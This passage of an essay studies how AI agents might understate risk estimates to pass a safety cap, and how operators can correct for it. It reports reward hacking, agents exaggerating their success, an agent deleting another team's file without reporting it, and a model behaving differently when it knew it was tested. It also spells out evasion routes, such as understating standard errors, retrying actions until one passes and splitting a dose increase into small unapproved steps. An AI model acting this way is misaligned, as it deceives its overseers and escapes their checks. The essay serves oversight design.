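Suppose instead that an agent earns a point each time it estimates a plan's exponent to be below a cap of 2, and that its plans have a true exponent of 2.2. If its estimates are unbiased and have a standard error of 0.3, 25% of the plans pass. If a variant of the agent gives estimates that are 0.3 lower, 63% pass, and it earns two and a half times as much reward. Training would favor the variant whether or not it had anything like an intention to deceive.

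Better measurements make this problem worse, although they reduce the optimizer's curse. With a standard error of 0.1, only 2% of the plans pass with unbiased estimates, while 84% pass with the variant, which now earns 37 times as much.

Nobody seems to have tested whether agents learn to understate exponents, but there is plenty of evidence of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how a task is graded. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews recent cases and concludes that training reinforces successful cheating. It also cites an analysis of real coding sessions in which agents often exaggerated their success.

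*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks. Developers had trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns reward. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), R1-Zero exploited the grading in 13.9% of cases and V3 in 0.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* considers the comparison suggestive because it covers a single model family.

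The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked whether AI models attempted forbidden shortcuts in its cybersecurity tests. All five models it examined did, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1% over 475 runs each (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Models asked about their cheating afterwards described it as wrong less than half the time (AISI, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*).

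Some newer models cheat much less. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) described tests by the safety firm Gray Swan in which the cheating rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as an earlier model, Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, but cautioned that models may recognize when they are being evaluated.

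*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the case closest to a misreported exponent. Claude Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the test environments. But in some runs, the numbers it gave when describing its solution differed from those in its code by enough to change what the solution did. In one environment, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the test measured agents' behavior. The post describes these results as very tentative.

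### Bias without a reward

An agent may favor a convenient answer even without a reward for doing so. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents a dataset, a research question and a paragraph stating a prior belief, for example that immigration weakens support for the welfare state. They told the agents to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

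Agents with opposing beliefs reported results that leaned in opposite directions. On the immigration question, the gap between their results was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The agents' gap arose partly because they explored different models and partly because they picked convenient results at the end. Yet an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports. In a sample of 40 reports, most of the human reviewers accepted 78%.

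Estimating an exponent involves similar choices. An agent that expected little harm from the pond chemical could test only small doses, where the exponent is lower, and defend this as more cautious.

### Using an upper confidence limit

The simplest remedy is to replace each estimate with an upper confidence limit, the estimate plus some number of standard errors. For a single action, a margin of two standard errors gives a limit that is too low only about 2% of the time. In the example with 100 equal actions, the same margin does much worse:

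| Margin (standard errors) | Average error of the chosen action's limit | Predicted harm at 100 times the dose | Chance that the limit is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 | 32 times too low | almost 100% |
| 2 | −0.15 | 2 times too low | 90% |
| 3 | +0.15 | 2 times too high | 13% |
| 3.28 | +0.23 | 2.9 times too high | 5% |

A margin of two standard errors removes most of the bias, but the limit is still too low in nine cases out of ten. To be 95% sure, the designer needs a margin of 3.28 standard errors, which gives a 95% chance that all 100 limits are valid at once. For a million actions, the margin would be 5.3 standard errors if the errors were still normally distributed that far from the mean. The designer also has to know how many actions the agent considered, including those it discarded.

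A larger margin also rejects more of the acceptable actions. With a cap of 2, an action with a true exponent of 1.5 passes 95% of the time without a margin, 37% with a margin of two standard errors and 9% with three. Running four times as many tests would halve the standard error and raise the 9% pass rate to 63%.

Sometimes the full margin is unnecessary. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) criticizes earlier methods because their intervals stay just as wide when one option is clearly the best. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared many corrections in simulations and found none that was best for every purpose. When the options differed greatly, the uncorrected estimate had the least bias.

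Smith and Winkler's remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. A common version moves every estimate toward the average of all of them, and moves them further when the estimates are noisier. In the example with equal exponents, this removes nearly all the bias. But Ben-Haim asks where the prior probabilities should come from. The method can also be dangerous when one action has a much larger exponent than the rest. If 99 actions have an exponent of 1 and one has an exponent of 4, Berman and colleagues' formula would typically reduce an estimate of 4 to about 2.5. At 100 times the dose, that understates the harm by a factor of about 1,000.

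Adding a margin for noise does not correct for the agent's incentives, because an agent that gains from a low limit can understate the standard error as well as the exponent.

### Fresh tests and a separate estimator

The operators can remove the selection bias by testing the chosen action again and using only the new results. Because these results did not influence the choice, their average error is zero, and a margin of two standard errors is as reliable as intended. However, the second round of tests may itself do harm. Splitting the existing tests into one half for choosing and one for estimating avoids that harm, but raises the standard error in each half from 0.3 to 0.42.

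The agent must not be able to keep trying actions until one passes. If every action has a true exponent of 2.5 and the operators check each new estimate against a cap of 2 with no margin, each action has a 5% chance of passing. After 15 actions, the chance that at least one has passed is more than 50%.

Operators could give the new tests to a separate estimator, a model whose reward depends only on accuracy. It would gain nothing from reporting a low exponent, but it would need its own computing power and access to the raw measurements. It should also choose the doses, since the agent could otherwise supply only those that make the exponent look low.

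The agent could still learn which plans have side effects that the estimator underestimates, especially if the estimates are used in the agent's training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports a similar problem with monitors that look for reward hacking. Penalizing the cheating that a monitor detected kept detectable cheating low, but the rate of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect was still high. Keeping the estimates out of training would reduce this risk, but it would also remove a useful signal for making the agent safer.

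### Several independent models

If four models each run their own tests and the operators average the results, the standard error falls to 0.15. The lowest of 100 averages is then 0.38 too low, which understates the harm by a factor of 5.7 instead of 32. If the operators instead use the highest of the four estimates for each action, the typical understatement falls to a factor of about 2.2.

Both methods require four times as many tests. If four models analyze the same count of dead fish, averaging their answers doesn't remove the errors in that count. The models may also share a bias. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps between opposing beliefs when they replaced Anthropic's Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex.

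Several models are more useful for checking how the agent analyzed its data. Miao and colleagues had agents with different beliefs generate thousands of analyses of the immigration data, kept the 4,392 that passed review, and calculated how extreme each published result was compared with those analyses. This cost about $100. A second set of analyses, generated by a different model, agreed with the first 93% of the time on whether a result was in the most extreme 5%. Operators could do the same with an exponent, and question the agent's estimate of 1.1 if 97 of 100 reasonable analyses of the same tests gave a higher exponent.

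### Scoring past estimates against outcomes

Operators can also compare the agent's estimates with what happened when it scaled up. If they can measure the resulting exponents accurately, 36 comparisons are enough to detect an average bias of 0.1 when each estimate has a standard error of 0.3. But they can make these comparisons only after any harm from scaling up has occurred, just as a self-adjusting penalty weight changes only after violations.

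If the operators score only the actions the agent chose, they can't distinguish dishonesty from the optimizer's curse. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) notes that selected options often do worse in later experiments or real use than first estimated. Even an honest agent choosing among 100 equal actions would show an average error of −0.75. The operators could also test a random sample of the actions the agent rejected. An honest agent's errors would average close to zero there, while an agent that lowers all its estimates would still have a negative average.

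Making accuracy part of the reward helps but leaves some incentive to cheat. Suppose the agent with a true exponent of 2.2 gains one point for passing the cap and loses ten times the squared error of its estimate, and the operators score every plan. For small changes, the chance of passing rises in proportion to how far the agent lowers its estimate, while the penalty rises only with the square of that amount. The agent does best by lowering its estimate by about 0.06, which understates the harm at 100 times the dose by a factor of 1.3. That error is tolerable, provided the agent can't tell which plans the operators will score. Claude Fable 5.2 changed its behavior when told about a test, which is a reason to doubt that this condition will hold.

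### Human approval for large extrapolations

A designer could require a person's approval whenever the extrapolation factor exceeds some limit. This limits the damage from any bias the other remedies miss. An exponent that is 0.75 too low understates the harm 32-fold at an extrapolation factor of 100, but only 5.6-fold at 10 and 2.3-fold at 3. The designer must measure the factor from the last dose a person approved. Otherwise the agent could raise the dose 100-fold in five steps of less than threefold each, without asking anyone.

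A low limit means many requests and long waits, and hurried reviewers may approve requests without checking them properly. AISI reports that checking for cheating already slows its evaluations. Using expert reviewers doesn't fully solve the problem. The reviewers in the study by Miao and colleagues had doctoral-level statistical training, but their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They saw a summary of each analysis, much like one in a published paper. Someone approving a hundredfold increase should also see the raw measurements and a log of every action and analysis the agent tried, kept by software the agent cannot edit.
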